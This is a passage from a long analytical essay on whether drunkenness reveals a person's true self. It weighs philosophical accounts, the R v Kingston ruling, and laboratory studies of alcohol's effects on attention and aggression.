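Sripada also holds that a care can exist without ever showing, just as a poison is still a poison when the person who swallowed it takes an antidote. This is coherent but easy to abuse, since anyone could claim that the man has always longed to humiliate his friend and has never shown it. Sripada's definition does at least suggest what evidence to look for. A man who wanted his friend humiliated for its own sake would be pleased when the friend lost a job and a little disappointed when he found a better one.

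A more serious difficulty is that almost any drunken act will have some small care behind it. In *Is Addiction an Expression of One's Deep Self?*, McConnell makes the related objection that Sripada's account holds people who are struggling to recover from addiction responsible for their relapses. Sripada says that Frankfurt's addict ranks his health and relationships far above the pleasure of the drug, so taking it does not express his self. Yet Sripada also says that a devoted wife who flirts with a colleague out of vanity does express hers, and it is hard to see exactly how the two cases differ.

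Arpaly and Schroeder (1999) argue in *Praise, blame and the whole self* that how much praise or blame someone deserves depends on how well the motive is integrated into their whole personality, which means how deep it is and how little it conflicts with their other deep attitudes. On this view, if a man feels contempt for his friend for three hours a year, and it conflicts with most of what he feels about him, he deserves a little blame. This seems a more sensible verdict on the dinner than a plain yes or no.

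Reis-Dennis (2017) argues in *Responsibility and the shallow self* that blame and resentment can be justified even when an act reveals nothing significant about the person's deep self. If that is right, the friend may be entitled to resent the remark, and the man may owe an apology, before anyone has decided whether he meant it.

### Where people place the true self

Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) found that ordinary people are more likely to see someone's true self in behaviour they consider morally good than in behaviour they consider bad. People's own values also affected their judgements. For example, when a man is attracted to other men but believes that homosexuality is wrong, conservatives are more likely than liberals to see his true self in the belief.

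In *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality* (2025), Lee and Feldman repeated the first two of the three experiments and again found that people see more of the true self in changes for the better than in changes for the worse. FORRT's catalogue of replications lists the attempt as successful in its entry *Value Judgments and the True Self*. But the effect was smaller. When participants had to choose between answers, whether the change was for better or worse accounted for about 20 per cent of the relevant variation, compared with 39 per cent in the original experiment.

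So two guests may disagree about a drunk man's true self because they disagree about what is good, even if they agree on every fact about him. The tendency also conflicts with how people usually apply the proverb. If it extends to drinkers, people should see an affectionate speech at the end of a party as the real man and an insult as the effect of the wine. This is a guess, because the experiments were about people who change morally, not people who drink.

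These findings make friends' opinions about someone's "real" self weak evidence for ownership, and no evidence about whether a motive existed or how strong it was. They also count somewhat against Sripada's claim that ordinary people already accept that a self can contain vices. They don't refute his theory, because he separates what a person cares about from what anyone believes that person cares about.

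### R v Kingston

In the criminal case *R v Kingston*, the English courts had to consider a desire that a drug had allegedly released. According to Tan (1993), in *Law Report*, Barry Kingston admitted to a sexual interest in boys. A man named Penn, who planned to blackmail Kingston, lured a 15-year-old boy to his flat, where the boy fell asleep after a drink and some cannabis. Penn invited Kingston to abuse the boy, and photographed and taped him doing so. Kingston's defence was that Penn had secretly drugged him too, that he would not otherwise have abused the boy, and that he remembered nothing.

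At the trial in 1992, the judge told the jurors to acquit Kingston if, because of drugs, he might not have intended the assault, but to convict him if they were sure that he had, because "a drugged intent is still an intent". They convicted him by ten votes to two, and he was sentenced to five years in prison (European Commission of Human Rights, *Kingston v. the United Kingdom*, 1997).

The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction in May 1993. Lord Taylor, the Lord Chief Justice, reasoned that the law forbids acting on such desires but not having them. If Kingston had acted on them only because another man had secretly removed his inhibition, then "the operative fault was not his", and punishing him would not serve the purposes of the criminal law.

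In July 1994 the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, unanimously reversed this decision. Tan (1994), in *Law Report*, summarises the judgment of Lord Mustill, who saw some attraction in the idea that people should not be punished for the results of events outside their control, but found no such principle in English law. Lawyers call the mental element of a crime *mens rea*, or "guilty mind", and the Court of Appeal had assumed that a man who was not to blame could not have one. Lord Mustill replied that "rea" refers to the criminality of the act in which the mind is engaged, not to its moral character. The trial judge's direction had been correct.

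Lord Mustill also declined to create a new defence. The law did not excuse people for irresistible impulses that came entirely from within, although these might be no more their fault than the effects of a secret drug. A new defence would require courts to hear witnesses on the defendant's personality and pharmacologists on which drugs weaken restraint, and defendants would be tempted to make false claims. He thought a judge could better allow for such circumstances when sentencing. The Court of Appeal let the conviction stand in March 1995. Under Crown Prosecution Service guidance applying the ruling to spiked drinks, a person who lost his inhibitions and did what he would never have done sober is still guilty if he formed the necessary intent.

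*Kingston* settles less about character than it may seem to. Kingston admitted the desire, and Tan reports that nobody alleged that the drug had created it. But by his own account, his self-control was ordinarily stronger than the desire, even in the presence of an unconscious boy. The courts did not have to decide whether that was true, or whether the desire was more truly his than the self-control. For the Lords, it was enough that he intended the act at the time, and a man can briefly intend an act that he would reject at any other time.

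The case is not evidence that drugs disinhibit people either. The trial judge let the jurors decide whether Penn had drugged Kingston at all, and their verdict fits either answer. The Lords assumed for the sake of argument that the drug had disinhibited Kingston, as the defence claimed, and considered what would follow. The cue-driven account could also explain the events, because Penn had supplied the invitation and the opportunity. Kingston's guilt doesn't depend on which account is right, since an act that follows a cue is still intentional.

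### What each account predicts

Experiments can test whether a motive existed before the person drank and when it prevails, but they can't settle whether it is truly the person's own. The table shows what the four accounts from the birthday dinner predict. A private sober measure is something like a diary or confidential questionnaire that the person completed days earlier, with no reason to be polite.

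| Question | Unmasking | Simple disinhibition | Cue-driven (alcohol myopia theory) | Expectancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the effect reverse when the salient cue is reversed? | No. A warning may hide the motive again, but drink should not add restraint. | No. Drinkers are never more restrained than sober people. | Yes. A salient inhibiting cue can make drinkers more restrained than sober people. | Only if people believe that drink works that way. |
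| Do only people with the prior trait respond? | Yes. | No. A passing impulse is enough. | No, but a trait can strengthen the impulse or make a cue more salient. | No. People who expect the effect respond. |
| Is drunken conduct consistent across situations? | Yes. The same motive keeps appearing. | Partly. Restraint is always weaker, but the impulses vary. | No. It changes with the salient cue. | It follows what people think drinkers do in each setting. |
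| Does it match private sober measures? | Yes, and better than sober public conduct does. | Weakly. | Only when the cue bears on the attitude measured. | It matches beliefs about alcohol. |
| Does it survive sobering up? | The motive does, though the person may hide it again. | Not necessarily. | No, unless the cue is still salient. | No, once the excuse has gone. |

The row on private measures is of little use without a comparison between drunken and sober remarks. Suppose a hundred people each describe a friend in confidence, then meet that friend twice, once while sober and once while drunk. Drunken remarks that match the confidential descriptions are not enough to support the unmasking account, because the sober remarks may match just as well. That account predicts a closer match when people are drunk, because politeness no longer hides their opinions. If the drunken remarks depend mostly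 on whether the friend has just teased or praised them, that favours the cue-driven account.

How people behave after sobering up is a less decisive test. Sevincer and Oettingen's drinkers later did no more to pursue their goals than the placebo group, which fits the view that alcohol had only briefly affected their judgement. But if drink unmasks motives, the wish could still be there, hidden again by caution. Researchers would therefore also have to measure the wish privately once people are sober.

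If a salient warning makes drinkers more careful instead of less, someone who thinks drink unmasks motives may say that it has uncovered their hidden caution. On Sripada's picture, the self has many conflicting cares, so one of them will nearly always fit. This explanation is worth taking seriously only if researchers identified the cautious people beforehand and only those people became more careful. Otherwise, the hidden motive is just a tendency to do whatever the dominant cue suggests, which is the cue-driven account.

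The two accounts can both be partly right, because myopia affects behavior only when the drinker has an impulse to act on. Teasing has no effect on a man who cares neither about his dignity nor about his friend's opinion. An experiment could measure people's contempt for a friend in advance, then give half of them alcohol and half a placebo, and have the friend tease half of each group. If alcohol increased insults only among the contemptuous, whether or not they were teased, the result would support the unmasking account. If it increased insults among everyone who was teased, the result would support the cue-driven account. The insults might also come mainly from contemptuous drinkers who were teased. In that case the contempt would have existed before the drinking, as the proverb implies, but the drinkers would have expressed it mainly when provoked.

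## Does alcohol narrow attention?

Alcohol myopia theory starts from the claim that drinking reduces how much a person can take in, and that the loss falls mainly on whatever is less salient. Researchers can test this claim about attention without insulting or tempting anyone. The theory needs both parts of the claim. If drinkers just took in less of everything, the mild man at the birthday dinner would miss part of the teasing along with his reasons for letting it pass, and the theory could not explain why the teasing had more influence on him.

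There is plenty of evidence that alcohol reduces attention overall. The evidence that it does so selectively is more mixed.

### Missing the gorilla

In 1999, the psychologists Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris showed people a film of two teams passing basketballs and asked them to count one team's passes. Partway through, a woman in a gorilla suit walked across the court. 44 per cent of viewers noticed her. The rest showed inattentional blindness, which means failing to see something in plain view while busy with something else.

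Clifasefi, Takarangi and Bergman repeated the test with drinkers in *Blind drunk* (2006). They considered two possible outcomes, according to Bayless, Harvey and Keating's *Effects of alcohol and task difficulty on visual tracking and inattentional blindness* (2022). Alcohol might narrow people's attention to the counting, so that fewer saw the gorilla, or it might make them concentrate less on the counting, so that more did. The drinkers' blood alcohol concentration averaged only 0.04 per cent. Eighteen per cent of them saw the gorilla, compared with 46 per cent of the sober group.

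That is a large difference, but Clifasefi and colleagues did not report how accurately people counted. The drinkers may have missed the gorilla because they were absorbed in counting, or because they were taking in less of the whole film.

It is also unclear which cue counts as salient under the theory. A gorilla on a basketball court is conspicuous, so one could have used the theory to predict that drinkers would stare at it. The result supports the theory only if the instruction to count made the passes the most salient cue. *Alcohol increases inattentional blindness when cognitive resources are not consumed* (Harvey, Bayless and Hyams, 2017) raises the same problem. In its example, a drunk driver is struggling with a complicated road system when a friend waves from the kerb, and the theory does not predict which of the two will hold her attention.

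They then ran the gorilla experiment in a student bar, using a later version of the film with two more surprises, a curtain that changes from red to gold and a player who walks off. They recruited 104 drinkers, with an average alcohol concentration of 0.05 per cent, and analysed the results of 98. Half had the easy task of counting all of one team's passes. The others counted bounced passes and passes through the air separately. The researchers expected alcohol to matter more in the harder task, which would leave less attention to spare.

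They found the opposite. In the easy task, people who had drunk more missed more of the surprises, and alcohol level accounted for 13 per cent of the variation. In the hard task it accounted for less than 2 per cent, which could easily have been chance. The researchers suggest that the hard task had already used up everyone's attention, so there was none left for alcohol to reduce.

This explanation is reasonable, but their own data give it little support. If the hard task had used up people's attention, those doing it should have missed more surprises than those doing the easy one. They missed an average of 2.55 out of three, compared with 2.41 in the easy task, and the difference was not statistically significant. The difference between alcohol's effects in the two tasks was not significant either, so alcohol may have had the same effect in both. People had also chosen how much to drink,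 and heavier drinkers may differ from lighter ones in other ways.

The counting scores are more informative. In the easy task, people who had drunk more also counted less accurately. If alcohol had only narrowed their attention to the passes, they should have counted just as well. Doing worse at both looks more like a general shortage of attention.

Bayless and colleagues later ran two laboratory experiments in which they randomly gave people alcohol or a placebo. The first used the gorilla film. Many students already know that film, so in the second experiment participants counted the bounces of letters moving around a screen while an unexpected symbol drifted across.

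| Experiment | Average blood alcohol of drinkers | Drinkers who noticed | Sober or placebo group who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clifasefi and colleagues, gorilla film | 0.04% | 18% | 46% |
| Bayless and colleagues, gorilla film | 0.07% | 20 of 40 (50%) | 17 of 39 (44%) |
| Bayless and colleagues, bouncing letters | 0.06% | 13 of 40 (33%) | 15 of 40 (38%) |

The two newer experiments combined show no difference, with about 41 per cent noticing in each group. They would very probably have detected a gap as large as the one in *Blind drunk*, but could have missed a gap of ten percentage points. Bayless and colleagues suggest that their participants, who were drunker, could feel the alcohol and tried harder to compensate. They also suspect that some had seen the film and did not admit it, but that would not explain the result with the bouncing letters.

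The one effect of alcohol in that second experiment was that drinkers who noticed the unexpected symbol counted nearly ten percentage points less accurately than drinkers who missed it. In the placebo group, noticing the symbol made no difference to counting accuracy. Drinkers apparently had trouble taking in the symbol and keeping an accurate count at the same time.

### Attention at the edges

In a 1974 experiment by Herbert Moskowitz and Satanand Sharma, alcohol slowed people's reactions to lights at the edge of their vision, but only if they also had to count the blinks of a light in the middle. Bayless and Harvey describe this experiment in *Testing Alcohol Myopia Theory* (2017) and build on it with a more elaborate task.

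Participants counted the flashes of a central cross while coloured circles appeared around it. A marker had shown them which circle to remember, and afterwards they had to say whether a new circle matched its colour. The researchers told them to keep their eyes on the cross and prioritise the counting. Forty-one students took part, and the analysis covered 33, of whom 16 had drunk alcohol and reached an alcohol level of about 0.07 per cent.

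Across both tasks, the drinkers were right 73 per cent of the time and the placebo group 88 per cent. Alcohol impaired memory for the circles more than it impaired the counting, as the theory had predicted. But the drinkers were clearly worse at both tasks when there were four circles, and their counting was statistically indistinguishable from the placebo group's only when there were six. As in the bar, alcohol impaired performance more in the easier version, although the researchers had expected the reverse. They suspect that in the harder version both groups disobeyed instructions and favoured the circles over the counting.

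*When alcohol narrows the field of focal attention* (Harvey, 2016) reports a larger experiment, which compared 31 drinkers with an alcohol level of about 0.08 per cent with 31 people who had drunk a placebo. Participants classified words by their middle letter, which kept their attention on a very small area. Occasionally, a surprise signal appeared at one of the letter positions. The drinkers responded more slowly than the placebo group when it appeared to the left or right of the middle.

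These experiments are the clearest laboratory evidence that alcohol narrows attention, and the effect is strongest when two things compete for attention. They are less direct evidence about drunken insults, because the reasons for restraint at a dinner party are not objects at the edge of vision. The theory is about salience, and an object at the edge of a screen is not necessarily less salient than one in the middle. In these experiments, the experimenter had usually also told participants that the central item was the important one.

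### Where drinkers look and what they remember

Eye-tracking comes closer to testing salience. Wagner and colleagues summarise two studies in which people looked at pictures such as a street assault with passers-by. As the theory predicts, drinkers looked longer than sober people at the assault and less at the passers-by, but the two groups looked at pictures of kitchens and landscapes, where nothing stood out, in much the same way. Wagner and colleagues also tracked people's eyes in one of their own gambling experiments. Drinkers paid more attention to poor odds when something made the odds salient, and that attention statistically accounted for their more cautious play.

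In one of the two picture studies, *The effects of alcohol intoxication on attention and memory for visual scenes* (2013), Harvey, Kneller and Campbell showed each person a photograph with either a striking or an unremarkable event at its centre, and asked for a description the next day, when everyone was sober. The drinkers' gaze narrowed to the centre whether the event there was striking or unremarkable, so they may have been looking at the middle of the picture more than at whatever stood out. Although they looked at the centre more, they remembered it no better than people who had viewed it sober, and they recalled less overall.

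Other memory experiments have given conflicting results. *The effects of acute alcohol intoxication on the cognitive mechanisms* (Colloff and Flowe, 2016) describes one by Nadja Schreiber Compo and colleagues that fits the theory well. Participants spent almost an hour talking to a "bartender" in a laboratory fitted out as a bar. Drinkers at 0.07 per cent recalled as many accurate details about the bartender as the other participants, but fewer about the room. But *An experimental examination of the effects of alcohol consumption*, a study of memory for a hypothetical rape, cites other experiments in which drunk and sober people both remembered salient details better than peripheral ones, by a similar margin.

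Colloff and Flowe designed a stricter test. They gave 100 women either tonic water or enough vodka to reach a blood alcohol level of about 0.06 per cent, and separately varied what the women believed they were drinking. The women studied 60 photographs of men's faces, half of which had an added feature such as a scar, a tattoo or a black eye. If alcohol makes people notice the scar and neglect the rest of the face, drinkers should later mistake a new face for one they studied when it has a scar they have seen before.

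The drinkers did not make that mistake more often than the sober women. They were about as accurate, but more willing to say they recognised any kind of face. Colloff and Flowe concluded that the results were "not in keeping with" alcohol myopia theory, and suggested that drinkers rely more on a vague sense of familiarity.

Memory is a poor measure of attention because a person can see something clearly and then fail to store it. *Acute alcohol intoxication and alcohol expectancy effects on women's memory* explains that alcohol interferes with the formation of new memories in the hippocampus. This could explain, without any narrowing of attention, why drunk witnesses give less complete accounts but not less accurate ones. That is the most consistent finding about drunk witnesses, and *What does current science tell us about the accuracy, reliability, and completeness* (2022) reports that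 a systematic review of 19 studies and a separate meta-analysis agreed on it. Most of the studies used alcohol concentrations between 0.03 and 0.09 per cent.

### Rival explanations

Even if alcohol narrows attention, something else might cause most drunken behaviour. The strongest rival explanation is that alcohol weakens people's ability to stop themselves. The psychologist Mark Fillmore has measured this ability with a cued go/no-go task. A rectangle appears on a screen, and the participant must press a key quickly if it turns green and do nothing if it turns blue. The rectangle's orientation usually predicts the colour. A participant who expects green prepares to press, so he has to stop himself if the rectangle turns blue.

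After a moderate dose of alcohol, people more often fail to stop themselves from pressing a key at a blue rectangle when a hint has misled them. Narrowed attention does not easily explain this, because the rectangle is the only thing on the screen. Unmasking explains it no better, because people have no long-suppressed wish to press the key. The result is good evidence that alcohol can weaken restraint without revealing any lasting motive.

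The same task shows that cues still matter. In a 2003 experiment, Cecile Marczinski and Fillmore found that alcohol did little harm to drinkers' restraint when they had an accurate hint that they would have to hold back. This result could fit either alcohol myopia or disinhibition, because the hint did not raise drinkers' restraint above the sober level. Stopping a finger within half a second is also very different from holding back a clever insult.

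The psychologist Jay Hull proposed in 1981 that alcohol reduces self-awareness. On his account, drinkers are less likely to notice that events bear on them, and so less likely to compare their behavior with their own standards. The mild man would hear himself insult his friend without thinking "I am being cruel". In a later experiment by Hull and colleagues, people who had drunk alcohol talked about themselves less in a short speech than people who had not. Hull's explanation is hard to separate from alcohol myopia, because one's own standards are the sort of abstract cue that drinkers should neglect according to alcohol myopia theory. Their predictions differ when a salient cue has nothing to do with the self. According to alcohol myopia theory, seeing a bouncer at the door should inhibit a drinker whether or not the drinker is thinking about what sort of person he is.

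Michael Sayette, a psychologist at the University of Pittsburgh, argues that alcohol disrupts appraisal, the process by which people connect new information with what they already know and judge how much it matters. In his account, a drinker sees a threat but does not grasp how bad it is. Drinking before bad news should therefore soften it, while drinking afterwards should help much less, because the person has already understood the news. In alcohol myopia theory, relief depends instead on having something else to attend to. Experiments on anxiety about giving a speech have tested this.

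Sayette also ran an experiment with Erik Reichle and Jonathan Schooler that produced one of the findings hardest to reconcile with the simple view that alcohol tightens focus. The Association for Psychological Science's *New Pitt Study on Alcohol Reveals Drinkers Not Only Zone Out* describes the experiment. Men who had drunk either alcohol or a placebo read part of *War and Peace* from a screen. They pressed a key whenever they caught themselves zoning out, and the experimenters also interrupted them at intervals to ask whether their minds were wandering at that moment.

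When interrupted, the drinkers were more likely to say they had been zoning out. According to the abstract, which Bownds (2009) quotes in *Lost in the sauce*, they were also less likely to catch themselves doing it, once the researchers had adjusted for how much more often it happened. So the drinkers' minds wandered from the task more often, and they took longer to notice.

Defenders of the theory can reply that a page of Tolstoy is not very salient and that a thought about dinner may be more so, but this reply is circular unless someone measures how salient the thought was. A fairer test would give drinkers passages that sober readers had rated as gripping or dull. If drink narrows attention to the salient cue, drinkers' minds should wander more than sober readers' from the dull passages but not from the gripping ones.

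Mind-wandering might also help explain the inconsistent gorilla results. A drinker whose attention has narrowed to the counting will miss the gorilla, but one whose mind has wandered from it may happen to see the gorilla. If alcohol does both, the effects could cancel out. Harvey, Bayless and Hyams offer a related explanation, which they admit is speculative, for why their hard task did not make people miss more.

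These explanations are compatible. Alcohol affects many parts of the brain, so it would be surprising if it impaired only attention.

### The same pattern without alcohol

If narrowed attention can make behaviour more extreme, it should do so in sober people too. The psychologists Andrew Ward and Traci Mann tested this with dieters, who usually want both to eat and to refrain. In *Don't Mind If I Do* (2000), they left people with tempting snacks and gave them either an easy or a demanding task. The demanding task led dieters to eat more, but not people who weren't dieting. Similarly, alcohol has only a small effect on people with no inhibition conflict.

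That result alone might only mean that self-control takes mental effort, so Mann and Ward changed the salient cue in *To Eat or Not to Eat* (2004). A mental load again made dieters eat more when food was the most noticeable cue, but when reminders of dieting were more noticeable, dieters under load ate less than those without one. Westling, Mann and Ward tested the idea with smokers in *Self-Control of Smoking* (2006) and found that narrowed attention could help them hold back if the salient cues discouraged smoking.

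The reversal is hard to explain if mental load only weakens restraint. Unmasking is also a poor explanation, unless the load revealed a hidden wish to eat in one room and a hidden wish to diet in the other. Beliefs about alcohol cannot have produced the reversal, since nobody had drunk anything. The experiments are good evidence that limited attention is enough to make people follow the dominant cue in either direction.

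The results with dieters show that narrowed attention can lead to more extreme behaviour, which is the second step of alcohol myopia theory. They are not evidence that alcohol works in the same way. A person memorising a number has less attention to spare for food, but she can still stop herself from pressing a key and can usually tell when her mind has wandered. A drinker may have trouble with all three. Only experiments with alcohol can show whether drinking narrows attention in the way the theory requires.

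### Work since 2024

Experiments indicate that alcohol reduces how much people can attend to, and that when two tasks compete, the less important one often suffers more. It is less certain that drinkers concentrate on whatever is most salient, though some recent writers treat this as settled. For example, *Myths of trauma memory* (2024), a review of how stress affects attention, describes alcohol as narrowing attention to cues that match whatever motive is salient at the time.

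Recent studies have not made it more certain that alcohol narrows attention. In *Drink and be merry?* (2025), researchers showed people realistic crowd scenes with a few characters in the foreground. They predicted that alcohol would narrow attention to these characters, so drinkers would respond more strongly than sober people to the characters' emotions, but they found no evidence of this. In *The effects of reward uncertainty*, Heck and colleagues (2026) used eye-tracking to study how people look at signals that predict a reward. Uncertainty about the reward changed where people looked, but alcohol did not. This is only weak evidence against the theory, because the experiment tested how rewards attract attention, not how people respond to conflicting cues.

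The theory most needs a study that measures attention and behaviour in the same people. FindATrial's *Examining how alcohol affects attention in young adults* describes one registered by the University of Washington, with a planned 100 participants aged 21 to 25. According to MedPath, a database of clinical trials, participants perform attention tasks in the laboratory before and after drinking. They then wear alcohol sensors on their skin for eight weekends and answer several surveys a day about what they are doing. If the people whose attention narrows most in the laboratory also take the most risks when drunk at weekends, that would support the theory's link between narrowed attention and behaviour in ordinary life. But everyone in the laboratory session gets alcohol, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the drug from those of expecting it or of repeating the tasks.

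## When does drink make people more aggressive, and when less?

Alcohol myopia theory predicts that a drunk man who is distracted from an insult could be calmer than he would have been sober. This would not happen if alcohol simply removed inhibitions. To test this, psychologists need a way to let drunk people attack someone without anyone getting hurt.

### A contest with nobody

Most of these experiments use a task that Stuart Taylor introduced in 1967. The participant believes he is competing with someone in another room to react faster to a signal. The loser of each round gets an electric shock. In the original version, each player chooses the strength of the other's shock before the round, on a scale from 1 to 10. In some later versions, the winner chooses it afterwards. There is no opponent. The experimenter decides beforehand who wins and how strong a shock the participant gets when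 he loses, and so can make the opponent seem mild or vicious. Aggression is measured by the average strength of the shocks the participant chooses, sometimes combined with how long he holds the button down.

The task works only if people believe the opponent is real. To convince them, Gallagher (2010), in *Building toward an Intervention for Alcohol-Related Aggression*, had each man answer questions for a video that his opponent would supposedly watch, then showed him a video of the "opponent" answering the same questions. Each man also heard a recording over an intercom, supposedly of his opponent having his pain threshold tested. Of the 200 men who took part, ten said afterwards that they had not believed the deception.

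Giancola (2002), in *Alcohol-Related Aggression during the College Years*, lists the main criticisms of the task. Participants may do what they think the experimenter wants, the shocks may measure something other than aggression, and there is no peaceful option. *Hit or Run*, which introduces an alternative task that lets people escape, similarly points out that people can usually walk away from real quarrels. Gallagher's participants could not choose a shock of zero, although they knew that the lowest setting was "definitely not painful".

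Giancola defends the task on the grounds that more aggressive people choose stronger shocks. Violent offenders choose stronger shocks than non-violent offenders, and so do adolescents whose teachers rate them as aggressive. People's choices also match their own reports of physical assault, but not measures of helpfulness or competitiveness. This is decent evidence that shock choices are related to aggression. But we can't tell from it how large a rise in shock settings corresponds to a punch, so the direction of an effect in these experiments is more informative than its size.

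### What the average hides

Drink makes people more aggressive on average. Phillips (2007), in *Testing the Role of Anxiety as an Underlying Mechanism*, counted more than 60 alcohol experiments that had used Taylor's task or a similar one. Giancola reports the results of two meta-analyses. In the first (Bushman and Cooper, 1990), people who had drunk alcohol were 0.61 standard deviations more aggressive than a placebo group. In the second (Bushman, 1993), the difference was 0.49. If scores are normally distributed, the average drinker was more aggressive than roughly 70 per cent of the placebo group.

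Believing they had drunk alcohol made people hardly any more aggressive. In the first meta-analysis, placebo groups were 0.10 standard deviations more aggressive than people who knew they were sober, and in the second the two groups were almost equally aggressive. Giancola warns against dismissing expectancy on this evidence, because a placebo might affect only people who think that drink makes them violent. He says the few experiments that measured such beliefs give modest to good support to the idea that the beliefs add to alcohol's effect. Phillips, whose thesis Giancola supervised, called much the same evidence "inconsistent at best".

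An average can also hide differences in the effect of alcohol. The average effect would be 0.5 standard deviations if every drinker became that much more aggressive, but also if half of them became 1.2 standard deviations more aggressive and the other half 0.2 less. The usual version of the task is likely to miss people who become less aggressive, because an opponent is giving the participant painful shocks and nothing else is going on. The meta-analyses therefore mostly measure how alcohol affects people who are being provoked.

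Ordinary drinking is much more peaceful. According to *Alcohol and Violence in the Emergency Room*, teenagers report two to ten fights per 1,000 drinking occasions. Giancola argues that simple disinhibition has little support because not everyone becomes aggressive after drinking, but disinhibition would not cause aggression in people who had no urge to hit anyone.

The same review gives striking figures for homicide in Europe between 1950 and 1995.

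An extra litre of alcohol per head went with a rise of 5.5 per cent in southern Europe, 8.5 per cent in central Europe and 12.4 per cent in northern Europe. On the expectancy account, this could be because northerners expect drink to make people violent. But northerners also drink to get drunk more often, so the same litre probably leads to more drunken evenings there.

Most of the experiments on cues have used only men. *Aggression in Women*, a review of laboratory and biological research, concludes that alcohol increases aggression in both sexes, but more in men and in people already inclined to it.

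Ito, Miller and Pollock (1996) examined whether inhibition conflict could explain why alcohol's effect on aggression is large in some experiments and small in others. According to Gallagher, their meta-analysis of 49 studies found that drinkers were clearly more aggressive than sober people when the dose and the conflict were both high, which agrees with Steele and Southwick's earlier result for social behaviour in general. But inhibition conflict did not adequately account for the differences between studies, so the theory leaves much of the variation unexplained.

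The gap in aggression between drunk and sober people also narrowed as provocation increased. This seems to count against alcohol myopia theory, because a worse provocation should be more salient. But severe provocation may make sober people retaliate as well, which would leave alcohol less restraint to remove. That explanation is plausible, but it fits simple disinhibition equally well.

### Insults and compliments

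Gallagher describes two experiments by Amos Zeichner and colleagues that varied the cue. In the first, from 1993, participants looked at words for personality traits for as long as they liked, and some of the words supposedly described them. Drinkers spent longer on unflattering words when the words were about them, but not on flattering ones. This suggests that drink drew their attention to personal threats rather than to anything personal.

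In the second experiment, from 1994, participants believed that another person was sending them words describing their personality, and they could respond with an electric shock at a level from 1 to 5. Drunk participants gave stronger shocks when the words were insulting than when they were kind. Sober participants responded less aggressively, and in much the same way to both kinds of words.

The result fits alcohol myopia theory, as it would nearly any theory of drunken aggression. Insults make people angrier than compliments do, so a drug that only weakened restraint would also have more effect after an insult. To distinguish the theories, an experimenter has to keep the provocation the same and vary how much attention the drinker can give it.

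### Giving a drunk man something else to do

In *Alcohol and Aggression*, Giancola and Corman had men drink alcohol or a placebo and then play Taylor's game against an opponent who gave them shocks. Some of the men also had to remember four items in the right order. Parrott reports that the drinkers' alcohol level averaged 0.09 per cent and that the men could earn extra money from the memory task. According to HealthDay (2007), the researchers told them that the memory task was the most important part of the session.

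The drinkers were the most aggressive group without the memory task but the least aggressive with it, when they gave milder shocks than men who had drunk a placebo. Parrott adds that the distraction calmed the drunk men but not the sober ones. If it had calmed everybody, the result would not be evidence about alcohol.

The earlier example of a sober man with a balance of +1 helps to show why simple disinhibition has trouble explaining this. If a memory task is the most salient thing in the room, then under alcohol myopia drink should halve both the provocation and the restraint, from 8 and 7 to 4 and 3.5, and the balance falls to +0.5. Under simple disinhibition, the balance would rise to +4.5 with or without the task. A defender of simple disinhibition could say that the task also weakens the provocation, but only for drunk men, which amounts to accepting that alcohol limits attention.

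Distracted drinkers might also score low on aggression because a drunk man doing two tasks at once presses the nearest button and lets go quickly, which the experimenters would record as mild behaviour. Giancola and Corman's second study makes this explanation less likely. They gave drinkers and a placebo group one of five levels of distraction, from no memory task to one with eight items. If being busy were enough to lower drinkers' scores, the men with eight items should have had the lowest scores, but they did not.

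The drinkers' aggression followed a V shape. It was lowest when they held four items in memory, while smaller and larger loads did not reduce it. Giancola and Corman had predicted that a moderate load would work best, because Steele and Josephs had found something similar with anxiety. Because this prediction was fairly specific, the result is one of the better pieces of evidence for the theory.

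It is less clear why the heaviest load failed. Giancola and Corman suggest that having to remember eight items may have frustrated the men, or that the men gave up on the memory task and went back to thinking about their opponent. The reaction times do not support the second suggestion, because all the distracted groups reacted more slowly than the undistracted men, with no significant difference between light, moderate and heavy loads. Men who had given up should have been about as fast as those with no memory task. Frustration is a simpler explanation, but it means that a memory task can itself provoke people, and researchers then have to know in advance how heavy a load will do so.

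Commenting on the study, Giancola told HealthDay that drinkers have so little attention that it goes either to the hostile cues or to the memory test, which is the cue-driven account. Surprisingly, he also said that alcohol "just allows what is already inside you to come out" and "takes the brakes off". He had in mind men who arrive at the laboratory believing that it is right to beat their wives.

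Both statements could be true of different people, since a man's beliefs may determine what he does once his attention is on a provocation. But the remark about brakes is wrong as a description of the experiment, because the distracted drinkers were less aggressive than the placebo group, and removing brakes would not make people less aggressive.

### Has anyone repeated it?

Gallagher's experiment, published with Parrott in 2011, is the closest repetition. She recruited men aged 21 to 35 in Atlanta and gave half of them orange juice containing 0.99 grams of alcohol per kilogram of body weight. Their breath alcohol averaged 0.09 per cent at the start of the tasks and 0.11 per cent at the end. The other half drank plain orange juice and knew it contained no alcohol, so there was no placebo group.

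All the men then lost four of six practice rounds and got the strongest possible shock each time. Each man also heard a recording in which the speaker called him "mentally slow" and looked forward to "nailing him with tens". Half the men also had to remember the order in which four squares lit up on a grid, and were promised another $30 for doing well.

Gallagher also measured attention. An aggressive word and a neutral word appeared on a screen, and then an arrow replaced one of them. A man attending to the aggressive word should respond faster when the arrow replaces it. In the table, a positive attention score means attention went towards the aggressive words. An aggression score of zero is the average for all the men, and the standard deviation is about 1.5.

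| Group | Aggression | Attention to aggressive words |
|---|---|---|
| Drunk, not distracted | +0.45 | +3.8 |
| Drunk, distracted | −0.29 | −15.9 |
| Sober, not distracted | −0.17 | −2.2 |
| Sober, distracted | −0.02 | +3.2 |

The distracted drinkers were less aggressive than the undistracted ones, as in the original study, though the difference only just reached statistical significance. They were also slightly less aggressive than the sober men, but that difference was not significant. Gallagher therefore did not replicate the more important finding that distraction makes drunk men less aggressive than sober ones.

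The failure is not strong evidence against the theory. In the worked example, distraction reduces a drunk man's balance from +4.5 to +0.5, which is only half a point below the sober level. Reliably detecting a drop of the size Gallagher observed, less than a fifth of a standard deviation, would take more than 400 men in each group, and she had about 40.

Alcohol did not significantly increase aggression among the undistracted men either. Gallagher attributes this to the extreme provocation, which may have made the sober men aggressive as well. The result may also reflect her exclusion of 21 men who did not follow the procedure, for instance by refusing to listen to the experimenter. If many of them were drunk, she may have removed some of the most unruly drinkers.

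The attention scores support the theory only in part. Distraction turned the drunk men's attention away from aggressive words, but not from words about anger or from the two kinds together. More seriously, a man's attention score did not predict how strong his shocks were. Parrott's later summary for general readers presents the attention results as support for alcohol myopia theory and leaves this out. Gallagher reasonably suggests that words on a screen may be too remote from a real opponent. Even so, her experiment did not show that attention was the reason for the change in behaviour, as it should be according to the theory.

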